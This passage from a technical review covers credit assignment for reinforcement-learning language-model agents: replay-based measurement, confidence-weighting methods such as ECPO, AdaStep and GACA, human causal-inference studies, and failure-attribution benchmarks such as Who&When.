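Restoring a language model from its text is not exact either. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, which changes with how the software groups its work. A tiny difference can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) estimated the credit of single tokens both by resuming the model's saved internal state and by feeding the text back in. The two methods disagreed on whether a token's credit was positive, negative or zero 14 to 28 percentage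 points more often than repeated saved-state measurements did.

Most of these changes were to or from zero, and they had no consistent direction, so averages over many tokens are largely unaffected. Lists of the most important tokens are less reliable, because a small change can move a token across the threshold. When Matteson used software whose arithmetic does not depend on the grouping, every difference disappeared.

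### Real tools and hosted models

Replay is harder when actions have effects outside the computer. Rerunning a refund 192 times, for example, would pay it 192 times. Shah's demonstrations therefore use imitation tools, and Li, Wang and colleagues run their agents in isolated copies of software projects. Replaying with an imitation tool measures the action's effect only in the imitation, which may lack the failures and delays of the real service. Saved web results have a similar limit, because a changed action may lead to a search with no saved result.

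Isolated copies can also fail without showing an error. In another test by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the software ignored the restored files and kept using a database in memory. Li, Wang and colleagues screen out unreliable tasks by running each one three times. This catches frequent problems, but a task that gives a different result in 5 per cent of runs would still give the same result all three times about 86 per cent of the time.

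Replaying an episode is also harder when the model runs on another company's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent such a model identical requests with the same random seed, and none of four repeated calls gave the same text. On a system they controlled, all 34 did. The sample is small, and the hosted service may have ignored the seed. An evaluator can still compare average success rates on such a service if the provider does not change the model between runs, but cannot hold the model's random choices fixed to see what a different action would have done in a particular episode.

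## Turning uncertainty about credit into a weight on learning

Measuring one action's effect by replay can take hundreds of runs, but methods such as GRPO often run each training task only eight times, so their credit estimates are noisy. One remedy is to multiply each estimate by a confidence weight, usually between 0 and 1, before updating the policy, so that unreliable estimates have less influence. Researchers have proposed several such weights, but some do not measure evidence about the action's effect.

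### Which values respond to evidence

Suppose the agent in the running example takes the action half the time, and the recorded success rates are 0.9 with the action and 0.6 without it. The table shows four possible confidence values after 10 runs with the action and 10 without, and after 1,000 of each.

| Confidence value | 10 runs of each | 1,000 runs of each |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval for the effect | −0.06 to +0.66 | +0.26 to +0.34 |
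| Probability that the action is better | 0.93 | almost 1 |
| Share of return variance explained by the action | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Entropy of the policy | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Only the first two change with the amount of evidence. The probability comes from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate as equally plausible, updated with the results. With enough runs, the probability approaches 1 even for an action that barely helps, whereas the interval also shows the size of the effect.

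The share of variance measures how much we can learn about the action from a single return. The two success rates are 0.15 above and below the overall rate of 0.75, so the variance between actions is 0.15², or 0.0225. The total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, so the share is 0.0225 / 0.1875 = 0.12. More runs don't change this share, because each outcome still depends mostly on luck.

Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices, and calculating it doesn't involve any observed rewards. A policy that picks with equal probability between two buttons that do the same thing has the highest possible entropy, even though the choice makes no difference.

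A fifth option is to train several value networks on different samples of the episodes and measure how much their predictions differ. Disagreement usually shrinks as the data grow, so it reflects evidence, but networks with similar designs and data can make the same mistake. Several networks as poor at ranking steps as the one Kazemnejad and colleagues tested might still agree closely. None of the five options accounts for hidden common causes, which need a separate sensitivity analysis.

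### Shrinking the credit of rarely tried actions

GiGPO computes step credit by comparing the returns of runs that reached the same state. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that these comparisons often rest on uneven numbers of trials, because as the policy improves, it repeats its most likely action and tries others only once. During training, the proportion of shared states in which at least one action had repeated trials rose from 9 to 28 per cent, though other actions in those states might have had only one.

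Their method, Evidence-Calibrated Policy Optimization (ECPO), calculates credit in five steps:

1. Group the runs that reached the same state by the action they took there, treating different wordings of one command as the same action.
2. Pull each action's average return towards the state's average. If an action has n trials, its estimate is (n × action average + κ × state average)/(n + κ), where κ is 2 in the experiments.
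3. Subtract the state's average from each estimate, and divide by the standard deviation of the estimates across actions. This gives the step credit.
4. Calculate a gate, ρ = tanh(N/2) × B/(B + W). Here N is the number of visits to the state, B is the variance between the actions' average returns, and W is the variance among returns that followed the same action.
5. Add ρ times the step credit to the usual GRPO advantage of the whole episode.

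The first factor of the gate lowers it when there are few visits. This factor is 0.76 for two visits and almost 1 for eight. The second factor is the share of variance that the action explains.

### Six successes in seven against one in one

Suppose eight runs reach the same state. Seven take action A, and six of those succeed. The eighth takes action B and succeeds. With uniform priors on both success rates, the posterior probability that B's rate is at most x is x². The probability that A is better is therefore the posterior mean of the square of A's rate, which is (7 × 8)/(9 × 10), or about 0.62. The probability that B is better is about 0.38.

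ECPO's shrinkage still puts B ahead. The state's average is 7/8, or 0.875, and the estimates are

A: (6 + 2 × 0.875)/9 = 0.861

B: (1 + 2 × 0.875)/3 = 0.917

The gap falls from 0.143 to 0.056, but no choice of κ could reverse the order, because shrinkage moves each estimate towards the same average and never past it. The two calculations give conflicting results because they use different priors. The uniform prior has a mean success rate of 0.5, while ECPO's formula is equivalent to a prior centred on 0.875. A prior centred there is reasonable if most actions in this state work about equally well, though that figure comes almost entirely from A's own runs. The 0.38 therefore depends on the prior as well as the data.

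The third step then undoes most of the shrinkage, because it divides each estimate's difference from the state's average by the standard deviation of the estimates, which is only 0.031. The differences are −0.014 for A and +0.042 for B, so the step credits are −0.45 and +1.34. Without shrinkage, they would have been −0.20 and +1.40. GiGPO instead divides by the standard deviation of the individual returns, which is 0.33, and gives B only 0.38.

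| Step credit | A, on average | B |
|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | −0.05 | +0.38 |
| ECPO before the gate | −0.45 | +1.34 |
| ECPO with the gate as calculated | −0.01 | +0.03 |
| ECPO with a gate of 0.5 | −0.22 | +0.67 |

Nearly all the suppression comes from the gate. B is 0.0022 and W is 0.1071, so the gate is about 0.02 and B's credit falls to 0.03. Li, Zhou and colleagues derive a bound in which shrinkage alone cuts a lucky action's credit to a third, but they wrongly assume that both methods divide by the same standard deviation.

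The last row matters because Li, Zhou and colleagues adjusted the calculated gate in their experiments, using two rules from an appendix with the same settings throughout. The gate is 0 for states at depths below 7. For deeper states with at least two visits, two actions and some variation in returns, it is at least 0.5. In this example, the gate would therefore be 0 or 0.5 instead of 0.02. In a deep state, the lucky action would get nearly twice as much step credit as under GiGPO.

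The gate can also open by chance. Even if none of the k actions tried in N visits has any effect, they will appear to explain (k − 1)/(N − 1) of the variance in returns on average. For two actions in eight visits, this share is one seventh. If all eight visits use different actions, it is 1, because no action has a second return to compare with its first. The gate is then almost fully open, although each action has been tried only once.

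The example also makes GiGPO look more biased than it is. Suppose the true success rates are 80 per cent for A and 50 per cent for B, again with seven trials of A and one of B. By a formula from Li, Zhou and colleagues, GiGPO gives B more credit than A in 40 per cent of such groups. But that calculation counts only B's lucky successes. When B fails, it receives strongly negative credit. Its average credit over all outcomes is about −0.63, so training correctly makes B less likely. Lucky successes therefore mainly add noise, and the better argument for ECPO is that it makes training steadier. Late in training, the standard deviation of the reward was 0.555 with ECPO and 0.746 with GiGPO.

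### What ECPO achieved

Li, Zhou and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on ALFWorld and WebShop, with three random seeds for each result. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, ECPO raised success from 87.5 to 92.7 per cent on ALFWorld and from 64.6 to 71.9 per cent on WebShop. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the gains over GiGPO were 1.1 and 2.3 points.

On ALFWorld with the smaller model, shrinkage alone reached 89.8 per cent and the gate alone 89.6. Each part helped, and the combination helped more. Success on tasks that involve placing two objects, however, fell from 91.7 to 81.7 per cent. Li, Zhou and colleagues suggest that such tasks need less correction, but with the larger model, success on them rose from 79.2 to 93.3 per cent. Results for single task types probably vary a good deal by chance.

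More runs per task also help. GiGPO reached 90.6 per cent with ten runs per task and 87.5 per cent with eight, but ECPO was ahead at every number of runs tested. On seven sets of search questions, where episodes are short, ECPO led by only about one point.

ECPO needs several runs to reach exactly the same state. If that rarely happens, as when the state includes everything the agent has written, ECPO falls back on whole-episode credit.

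### The best weight for a single return

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStep*, derive a weight from a stated goal. They look for the factor w, one for each state, that brings the weighted credit as close as possible to the true advantage A. If Â is the estimate, this means minimising the average of (wÂ − A)², and the solution is

w = E[ÂA]/E[Â²]

When Â is a single return minus the state's average, and the returns at that state are independent draws, w is exactly the share of the variance in returns explained by the action, which is 0.12 in the running example. If the credit came from the average of 100 returns for each action instead, w would be about 0.93, because averaging removes most of the luck. A weight of 0.12 therefore means that one return is a poor guide to the action's effect, not that the effect itself is uncertain.

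Minimising the error of each estimate is also not the same as learning as fast as possible. In the coin example, where acting always adds 1 to a return of 0 or 100, the weight is about 0.0001. This weight is correct for a single episode, but it would remove almost all the credit from an action that always helps.

Wang and colleagues give an example from WebShop in which two runs both click the correct flavour of a snack. One finishes in 8 steps, while the other visits more pages and finishes in 23. Because later rewards count for less, GiGPO gives the same click an advantage of 3.33 in the first run and −1.51 in the second. AdaStep gives it 1.07 and 0.35.

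They also tested the credit directly on 3,666 groups of recorded WebShop steps. They estimated each action's advantage from a separate part of the data and measured how far the weighted credits were from that estimate. AdaStep had a smaller squared error than GiGPO, a fixed weight of one half, or no step credit.

To estimate the weight, a state needs at least two actions with at least two returns each. Wang and colleagues tried three default weights for other states whose returns vary:

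| Default weight | WebShop success | ALFWorld success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1% | 92.2% |
| average of the estimated weights | 77.0% | 96.1% |
| 1 | 82.4% | 97.6% |

AdaStep sets this weight to 1. Action B in the earlier example has only one return, so AdaStep would leave its GiGPO step credit of 0.38 unchanged. This choice does not follow from AdaStep's theory, which does not cover such cases, but it suggests that discarding credit based on few returns can harm learning more than keeping the noise would.

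### A gate that needs only two outcomes

A yes-or-no rule can also work. *Gated-BEPO* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) merges identical observations from a task's runs into a graph and calculates each state's value by averaging over the transitions recorded from it. It uses the step credit based on these values only in states that led to at least two different next states, where it also reduces the weight of the whole-episode credit. In all other states, it uses only the whole-episode credit.

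On WebShop, using step credit everywhere gave a success rate of 70.4 per cent, and the gate raised it to 75.9. Stricter gates did worse than this one. Requiring three visits gave 72.0 per cent, and requiring three different next states gave 66.8. Weights that rose gradually with the number of visits or next states also did worse. However, these comparisons used one training seed, and the pattern is uneven. A gate that required two visits but only one next state was between no gate and the best gate in strictness, but it gave 62.5 per cent, lower than both.

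The gate checks only whether outcomes differed, so it can open even when the action has no effect. This would happen in the last state of the luck branch, where a win and a loss count as two next states. The gate removes comparisons that are impossible to make, which is a weaker test than measuring evidence.

### Using the policy's own uncertainty

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method, GACA, that decides how to combine credit for the whole episode with GiGPO's credit for the step. It measures how improbable the model found its own response, as the average negative logarithm of the token probabilities. Dividing by the average for the episode gives a score c, and the weight on the step credit is

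λ = min(0.5 + 0.25c, 1)

The advantage is (1 − λ) times the episode credit plus λ times the step credit. A response of average surprise gets λ = 0.75, and one at least twice as surprising as average gets only step credit.

The argument for this rule is that surprising responses should occur in states where the policy might take several different actions, and that different actions should lead to different results. If so, fine-grained credit is most useful in these states.

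An executed replay tested both links on 64 states from 32 ALFWorld tasks. Two fresh responses chose different actions 17.9 per cent of the time at the more surprising state of each pair and 10.4 per cent of the time at the less surprising one. This supports the first link, that policy uncertainty shows where the agent's choices vary. The experiment gives no support to the second link, that policy uncertainty also shows where those choices matter. The variance in expected return between actions was 0.17 at the more surprising states and 0.25 at the others, and the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from −0.36 to +0.20.

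GACA nevertheless did well in training. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, it reached a success rate of 96.9 per cent, compared with 93.1 for the best fixed mixture. Shuffling the scores within each episode lowered success to 88.5 per cent, which suggests that it matters which steps get which weights. But the shuffled weights also did 3.9 points worse than a constant weight of 0.75, even though their average was close to 0.75 and most of them lay between 0.62 and 0.90. Only one model was trained per backbone, so some of these gaps may be due to chance. The 96.9 per cent also comes from the best checkpoint in 300 updates, chosen by its score on the same evaluation. After 150 updates, the usual length for GiGPO, success was 92.2 per cent.

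Comparisons between papers are no more reliable, because the papers report different scores for the same baseline, GiGPO. The table lists success rates for the 7-billion-parameter model, including the GiGPO score each paper reports.

| Method | ALFWorld, GiGPO | ALFWorld, new method | WebShop, GiGPO | WebShop, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECPO | 90.8 | 91.9 | 72.4 | 74.7 |
| Gated-BEPO | 90.8 | 94.7 | 72.8 | 77.0 |
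| GACA | 90.8 | 98.2 | 75.2 | 83.6 |
| AdaStep | 92.7 | 97.7 | 77.6 | 82.4 |

GiGPO's score on WebShop varies by 5.2 points, which is larger than three of the four gains on that benchmark. On ALFWorld, the GACA paper also cites a GiGPO result of 95.6 per cent from a newer version of the training software. The table therefore cannot show which kind of weight is best.

### What a weight does to the policy gradient

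The average policy-gradient update in state s, before any weighting, is

g(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) A(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s)

If the weight depends only on the state, it factors out of the sum and the update becomes w(s) g(s), which changes the speed of learning but not its direction. AdaStep's weight and Gated-BEPO's gate on step credit both have this form if we treat them as fixed. In practice, both methods estimate them from the same returns as the credit, so luck in those returns can affect both the weighting and the credit.

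Weighting states differently can change the direction of the whole update even when each state's own update keeps its direction, because a language model uses the same parameters in every state. Suppose one state pushes a shared parameter up by 0.3 and another, visited equally often, pushes it down by 0.2, for a total of +0.1. If the first state has a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1, the total becomes 0.15 − 0.2 = −0.05, so the parameter moves down instead of up.

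A weight that depends on the action can change the direction even within one state. Suppose the policy has an adjustable score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities with the usual softmax function. The push on the score of action k is then

π(k) × [w(k) A(k) − Σ_a π(a) w(a) A(a)]

The sum is zero without weights, because advantages average zero under the policy, but weighting generally makes it nonzero. In the following example, the two rare actions have a weight of 0.1 and the common one has a weight of 1. The policy's average success rate is 0.74.

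| Action | Probability | Success rate | Advantage | Weighted advantage | After subtracting the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.16 | +0.016 | −0.027 |
| Y | 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.06 | +0.060 | +0.017 |
| Z | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.64 | −0.064 | −0.107 |

X is the best action, but the weighted update makes X less likely and Y more likely. More episodes would not correct this, because the calculation already uses exact advantages.

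With only two actions, positive weights can make the update favour the worse one if the baseline is inaccurate, but not if the advantages are exact. For example, if the success rates are 0.9 and 0.6, the baseline is 0.5, and the weights are 0.2 for the better action and 1 for the worse, the weighted advantages are 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.08 and 1 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.10, so the update favours the worse action. Without weights, the advantages would be 0.4 and 0.1, and the difference between them would be 0.3 whatever the baseline.

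ECPO shrinks an action's difference from the state's average according to how often the action was tried, keeping a third of the difference after one trial and seven ninths after seven. GACA's weight depends on the sampled response. This would be harmless if GACA mixed two unbiased estimates of an advantage, but episode credit compares a run with the average for the whole task, so it includes a bonus for being in a good state. Under a constant mixture, this bonus cancels out over the actions. Under GACA, surprising responses get a smaller share of it, which puts them at a disadvantage in good states and at an advantage in bad ones.

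### The price of caution

Low weights protect an agent from lucky successes, but they also slow its learning from good actions it rarely tries. An action with a probability of 1 per cent appears in only about 8 per cent of groups of eight runs. If the training program cuts its credit to a third, the agent needs about three times as many appearances to learn the same amount. Low weights can also help rare actions, because an unlucky failure counts less against them.

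Many exploration methods do the opposite and favour uncertain actions, because trying them yields the most information. The same evidence about A and B can support either approach. With uniform priors, there is a 95 per cent chance that A's success rate is above 0.53, and the same chance that B's is above 0.22. A cautious agent that compares these lower limits prefers A. There is a 5 per cent chance that A's rate is above 0.954, and the same chance that B's is above 0.975, so an optimistic agent that compares upper limits prefers B. Thompson sampling, a long-established compromise, picks each action with a probability equal to its chance of being the best, and would try B 38 per cent of the time.

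*Pinpointing Crucial Steps* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses both attitudes in turn when training a model on mathematics. In correct solutions, it gives extra credit to steps that the model was uncertain about and that seem to contribute to the answer. In a second stage, it also multiplies each token's credit by 1 plus the token's probability, which favours choices the model already makes confidently. That probability is not evidence that the token helped, and because this weight depends on the action, it can bias the update.

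Training with the method gave an average score of 51.4 per cent on four sets of problems, compared with 44.8 per cent for GRPO. This comparison tests the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the exploration bonus contributed. The gains are also weak evidence that the method assigned credit correctly, because the model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which improved greatly even with random rewards in experiments by Shao and colleagues.

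*Self-Credit* (2026) also changes its weights over time. It multiplies each turn's advantage by a weight based on which turns the model cites and penalises repeated failed searches. The penalty is strong early in training to stabilise the agent's behaviour and weaker later to allow more exploration.

Caution and exploration conflict mainly because a policy-gradient update both records what the agent learned from a run and changes how often the agent will try the action again. An agent that could control these separately would make only a small update after B's single success but still try B again soon. A lower weight on the update only limits the harm from having too little evidence about B's effect. If the environment allows replay, the agent can gather more evidence, and eight more runs of B from the same state would lower the standard deviation of its estimated success rate from 0.24 to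 less than 0.15.

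## How people judge whether they caused an outcome

People seem to use something similar to the engineered confidence weights described above. They learn less from an outcome when they suspect that someone or something else produced it.

### Learning less when someone else may be responsible

*Causal Inference About Good and Bad Outcomes* (Dorfman, Bhui and colleagues, 2019) used two experiments, with 80 and 255 people, to test how people judge whether they caused an outcome. Players imagined they were mining for gold and repeatedly chose between two mines, one of which was better. In one territory, a bandit sometimes replaced the gold with rocks, and in another, a tycoon sometimes left extra gold. Players knew which territory they were in, but not when the bandit or tycoon had intervened.

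The model behind the experiments calculates ψ, the probability that an outcome came from the chosen mine and not from the hidden agent. It then scales the learning step by ψ:

new θ = θ + α ψ (r − θ)

Here θ is the estimated chance that the mine gives gold, r is 1 for gold and 0 for rocks, and α is the learning rate. The difference r − θ is called the prediction error. By Bayes' rule,

ψ = P(r | mine) P(mine) / [P(r | mine) P(mine) + P(r | agent) P(agent)]

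A later brain-imaging study, *Causal Inference Gates Corticostriatal Learning* (Dorfman, Tomov and colleagues, 2021), used the same game with two territories. The agent intervened on 30 per cent of trials. On the others, the better mine gave gold 70 per cent of the time and the worse one 30 per cent. For a player who knows these rates, ψ is as follows:

| Outcome | Better mine | Worse mine |
|---|---|---|
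| rocks in the bandit's territory | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| gold in the bandit's territory | 1 | 1 |
| gold in the tycoon's territory | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| rocks in the tycoon's territory | 1 | 1 |

The weights correct for the bandit's thefts. In his territory, the better mine gives gold on only 49 per cent of trials, so a learner without weights would settle on an estimate of 0.49. With the weights, the estimate settles at the true rate of 0.7, because there the average increase per trial from gold (0.49 × 0.3 × α = 0.147α) equals the average decrease from rocks (0.51 × 0.7 × 0.41 × α ≈ 0.147α).

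People's choices fitted this pattern. They learned less from losses than from wins in the bandit's territory, and the reverse in the tycoon's. In the sample of 255, people repeated a losing choice more often if they blamed the agent, but this effect on single choices was small (0.19 standard deviations).

In the 2021 study, Dorfman and colleagues analysed data from 31 people, who each played 120 trials in a scanner. They compared three models of how these people learned. The best model set the prior probability of intervention to each person's average judgement of how often the agent had intervened. The probability that this model was the most common in the population was 0.82, against 0.17 for a version that used the announced rate of 30 per cent and 0.001 for a model with four separate learning rates and no causal inference.

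These players also blamed the agent for losses more often than they credited it with wins. Dorfman and colleagues describe this as consistent with a self-serving bias, but at least part of the asymmetry may be sound reasoning. A rational player who keeps choosing the better mine would do the same, because that mine usually gives gold. The bandit causes 59 per cent of that player's losses in the bandit's territory, while the tycoon causes only 38 per cent of the wins in the tycoon's territory.

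In the scans, activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, varied with the ordinary prediction error. Activity in part of the dorsal striatum varied with the prediction error multiplied by ψ, and activity in the right anterior insula and the inferior frontal gyrus varied with ψ itself. Statistical modelling of the connections supported a path from the insula to the dorsal striatum.

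The evidence for this division of labour is modest. The two kinds of prediction error had a correlation of 0.81, and the researchers found no significant difference anywhere in the brain when they contrasted the two directly. The division appeared only when they compared separate models at each point in the striatum. Their design also could not distinguish prediction errors from simple wins and losses.

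A learner may know that someone else caused an outcome and still not discount it. Cohen, Nussenbaum and colleagues (2020), in *The rational use of causal inference to guide reinforcement learning*, gave a similar game to 90 people aged 7 to 25. Players of all ages tended to attribute each kind of outcome to the right agent. But a model with one learning rate and no discount for interventions best fitted the choices of children under 13, while models that used causal beliefs best fitted those of adolescents and adults.

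### How strong a cause is, and how sure one can be that it exists

The weight ψ concerns the source of one outcome. People also judge from a series of outcomes whether an action has any effect, and psychologists have proposed several measures of what they are judging. The simplest is the success rate with the action minus the success rate without it, which is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 in the running example.

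Patricia Cheng proposed another measure, causal power, in 1997. It divides the difference by the failure rate without the action:

causal power = (0.9 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.75

If the action never does harm, its causal power equals the probability of sufficiency, the chance that it turns a failure into a success. An action that raises the success rate from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.1 but has a causal power of 1, because every attempt that would have failed without it succeeds with it.

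Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed causal support in 2005 as a measure of the evidence that a link exists at all:

causal support = log [P(data | link) / P(data | no link)]

Each probability is an average over all the strengths that the causes might have. The next table uses natural logarithms and assumes that every strength is equally likely beforehand and that the action can only help.

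| Measure | 10 runs of each | 100 runs of each | 1,000 runs of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in success rates | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Causal power | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Causal support | 1.1 | 11.5 | 124 |

The difference and the causal power measure strength, so they don't change with the number of runs if the success rates stay the same. Causal support grows with the number of runs, so it measures confidence. With 10 runs of each, the data are about three times as likely if there is a link as if there isn't. Starting from even odds, this gives a 0.75 probability of a link, which equals the causal power only by coincidence. With 100 runs of each, the probability is above 0.9999.

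Causal support can also be negative. If the agent succeeds in six of ten runs with the action and in six of ten without it, the support is about −0.6, which is weak evidence against a link.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum argued that people who seem to be rating the strength of a cause are often rating the evidence for it. In *Bayes and blickets*, Griffiths, Sobel and colleagues note that people can infer new causal relations from only a few observations, and study how prior knowledge affects these inferences in children and adults.

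Causal support does not account for hidden common causes. In the pooled log of coding tasks, support for the shortcut is about 7, which means the data are roughly 1,000 times as likely if the shortcut helps as if the route makes no difference. Support is this high even though most of the shortcut's lead came from the easy tasks.

### Superstition and the illusion of control

In 1948, the psychologist B. F. Skinner described an experiment in which a feeder gave hungry pigeons food at regular intervals, whatever they did. Six of the eight birds developed a distinctive habit, such as turning in circles or swinging the head. Skinner proposed that each bird began to repeat whatever it happened to be doing when food arrived, which made food more likely to coincide with that action again. He compared this to human superstition.

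A policy gradient makes the same kind of mistake, but its errors tend to cancel as long as the policy still tries alternatives. A bird that turns in circles before every meal cannot find out that food would also come if it stood still.

John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated Skinner's experiment in 1971 and recorded the pigeons' behaviour throughout the intervals between meals. Late in the interval, as food became due, nearly all the birds pecked, rather than each settling on a different accidental habit. Turning and similar movements occurred mostly earlier, when food never came, so coincidence with food could not have been reinforcing them. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that much of the behaviour was what hungry pigeons naturally do while expecting food or waiting for it. Skinner's birds may therefore not have been acting as if they caused the food.

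The evidence for mistaken beliefs is better in people, because they can report them. Ellen Langer coined the term "illusion of control" in 1975 for an unreasonably high expectation of personal success. In her best-known experiment, people who had chosen their own lottery ticket asked for an average of $8.67 to sell it, compared with $1.96 for people who had been given one. But people might also ask more for a ticket they chose because they expect to regret selling it more if it wins, so the higher price may not reflect a belief in better odds.

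In 1979, Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson asked students directly how much control they had over a light. On each trial, students chose whether to press a button and then saw whether the light came on. When it came on 75 per cent of the time whatever they did, students who were not depressed greatly overestimated their control. They were more accurate when it came on 25 per cent of the time. In both cases the difference between the rates with and without a press is zero, but a light that comes on more often follows a press by coincidence more often. If someone presses on 80 per cent of trials, the light follows a press on 60 per cent of all trials at the higher rate and 20 per cent at the lower rate.

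People can credit an outcome to an earlier choice rather than their most recent one. *Neural mechanisms of credit assignment for delayed outcomes during contingent learning* (Witkowski, Rondot and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 20 participants chose between shapes that led to different gift cards. In some blocks, they saw the result of each choice only after making the next one. They had been told about this delay, and they mostly credited each result to the earlier choice that had produced it.

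### Claiming skill and blaming luck

Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Blaming luck, claiming skill*, studied the errors people make when judging their own part in an outcome. Participants had less than a second to hit a cartoon mole on a touchscreen. In skill periods, they succeeded if they hit it close enough to the centre, with the allowed distance set so that each person would succeed about half the time. In random periods, success was a coin flip. The periods changed without warning, after an average of about 29 trials. After each trial, participants judged whether the result reflected skill or chance and rated their confidence.

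Sixty-six people took part, and their judgements were right 65 per cent of the time on average. The main analysis leaves out 15 of them, who did no better than chance or gave nearly the same answer or confidence rating throughout. The remaining 51 chose "skill" more often after a success and "chance" more often after a failure, so they tended to misjudge lucky successes in random periods and their own misses in skill periods.

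A slight tendency in this direction would have been justified, because participants succeeded on 56 per cent of trials in skill periods and 50 per cent in random ones. If both kinds of period are equally common, a success alone raises the probability of skill only to 53 per cent, and a failure lowers it to 47 per cent. The position of the hit is more informative, because a failure after a central hit suggests a random period, as does a success after a hit near the edge.

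Okamoto and colleagues fitted a model that accumulates such mismatches as evidence for chance and includes each person's own idea of how close to the centre a hit must be to count as good. On average, the fitted limit was almost twice the true distance, so people counted many poor hits as good ones. This error can produce both halves of the bias, because someone who mistakes a poor hit for a good one will see bad luck if it fails and a deserved success if it succeeds by luck.

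Forcing the model to use the true limit raised its average AIC, an error score where lower is better, from 463.9 to 525.5. Removing either of two differences in how the model treats successes and failures raised the score less, to 483.3 or 502.0. Misjudging the hit therefore seems to matter more than interpreting the result in a biased way. But participants never saw the true limit, so some may have judged their hits accurately and thought the task was easier than it was. Okamoto and colleagues consider this less likely, because participants had practised for 80 trials with feedback on whether each period was skill or chance, though they cannot rule it out.

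Confidence ratings did not correct the bias. Participants were generally more confident in right judgements than in wrong ones, but their confidence was a less reliable sign of being right after failures in skill periods. Okamoto and colleagues conclude that people were overconfident when they blamed failures on chance, but not when they took credit for successes. Participants were also less likely to change a judgement when they felt confident in it, so overconfidence could make them keep a wrong excuse for longer.

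### When the belief behind the weight is wrong

In the mining model, such excuses can lead a person to prefer the worse of two methods. Suppose the person's favourite method succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the other succeeds 60 per cent. Nothing interferes with either, but the person believes that bad luck ruins 30 per cent of attempts with the favourite. If the person weights each failure by the matching ψ, the estimate for the favourite settles at 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, while the estimate for the other method settles at 0.6.

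More experience would not correct this. The person blames bad luck for spoiling 30 per cent of attempts with the favourite and expects it to succeed on 71 per cent of the rest, which is 50 per cent overall. The favourite does succeed 50 per cent of the time, so the results never contradict the belief. If the person made the same excuse for both methods, the estimates would be 0.71 for the favourite and 0.86 for the better method. Both would be too high, but the better method would still rank higher. A biased belief harms choice most when it leads people to excuse one option's failures more than another's.

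In *Active disambiguation guides inferring controllability and cause in social interactions*, Spiering, Trier and colleagues (2025) found a similar ambiguity in games with a fictional partner. The feedback was the average of the two players' performances, weighted by how much control each had. Participants (31 in a scanner and 36 online) learned to predict the feedback better than they learned its causes, because different combinations of causes can produce the same feedback. When they knew how much control they had, they adjusted their opinion of their own performance more if they had more control.

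When the causes were unclear, participants sometimes played badly on purpose. Suppose a player scores 60 and the feedback is 70. The player might have half the control and a partner who scores 80, or a quarter of the control and a partner who scores about 73. If the player deliberately scores zero, the feedback will be 40 in the first case and 55 in the second. Participants made such extreme errors on 20 to 29 per cent of trials with a partner, but on only 2 to 4 per cent when playing alone. Those who made them more often also reported doing so afterwards, which suggests that the errors were deliberate.

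Spiering and colleagues report that these tests reduced uncertainty and helped participants assign credit more accurately. The person with the favourite method could also run a test by removing the supposed source of bad luck and checking whether the success rate rises to 71 per cent. Such tests may be rarer outside the laboratory, because these participants earned their bonus for accurate ratings, whereas failing deliberately at work usually has bad consequences.

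## Testing whether credit scores find the actions that mattered

A player who scores zero on purpose is testing a belief about who controls the feedback. Developers can also test the credit scores they give to an agent's actions. There are four kinds of test, and each answers a different question:

- Planted cause: spoil a successful run at a known step, and check whether the score points to that step.
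- Executed replay: measure each action's effect by rerunning the episode, and check whether the scores agree.
- Choice of intervention: change the action at the step the score selects, and check whether this rescues more runs than a change elsewhere.
- Training: train one agent with the scores and another without them, and compare the results.

### Finding a known mistake

The Who&When benchmark (2025) contains 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. Annotators labelled the decisive error in each run, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) tests step scores on these runs by counting how often the lowest-scored step is the labelled error.

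When the benchmark appeared, its best baseline found the labelled step in about 14 per cent of runs. *AgenTracer* describes an 8-billion-parameter model, trained on replayed runs and planted faults, that beat large proprietary models by up to 18 per cent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that models without such training still have weak step accuracy when simply asked for the answer, and that larger models are not consistently better. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) first narrows each run down to a set of suspect steps. In 869 runs from several datasets, this set included the labelled step 42.0 per cent of the time, compared with 14.2 per cent for random sets of the same size. The filter therefore discards the labelled step in most runs before the final choice.

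Some of the labels are doubtful. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs in Who&When ended when a content filter blocked a request and the program crashed. In 25 of these runs, the experiment script then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The labels attribute the failure to the coordinating agent in 4 of the 25 and to another agent in 21, so a method that correctly attributed it to the crash would score zero on all of them.

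A single label also can't adequately describe some failures. Shah's simulated failure needed two bad steps, and correcting either one would have helped equally. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that failures often have several plausible responsible steps, and its benchmark allows for more than one.

*Who&When Pro* creates failures with known causes by replaying a successful run up to some step, inserting an error there, and letting the run continue. It keeps only the errors that turn the success into a failure (*ReCast*, 2026). It contains 12,326 failed runs from 26 source benchmarks, each labeled with the responsible agent, the step and the type of error.

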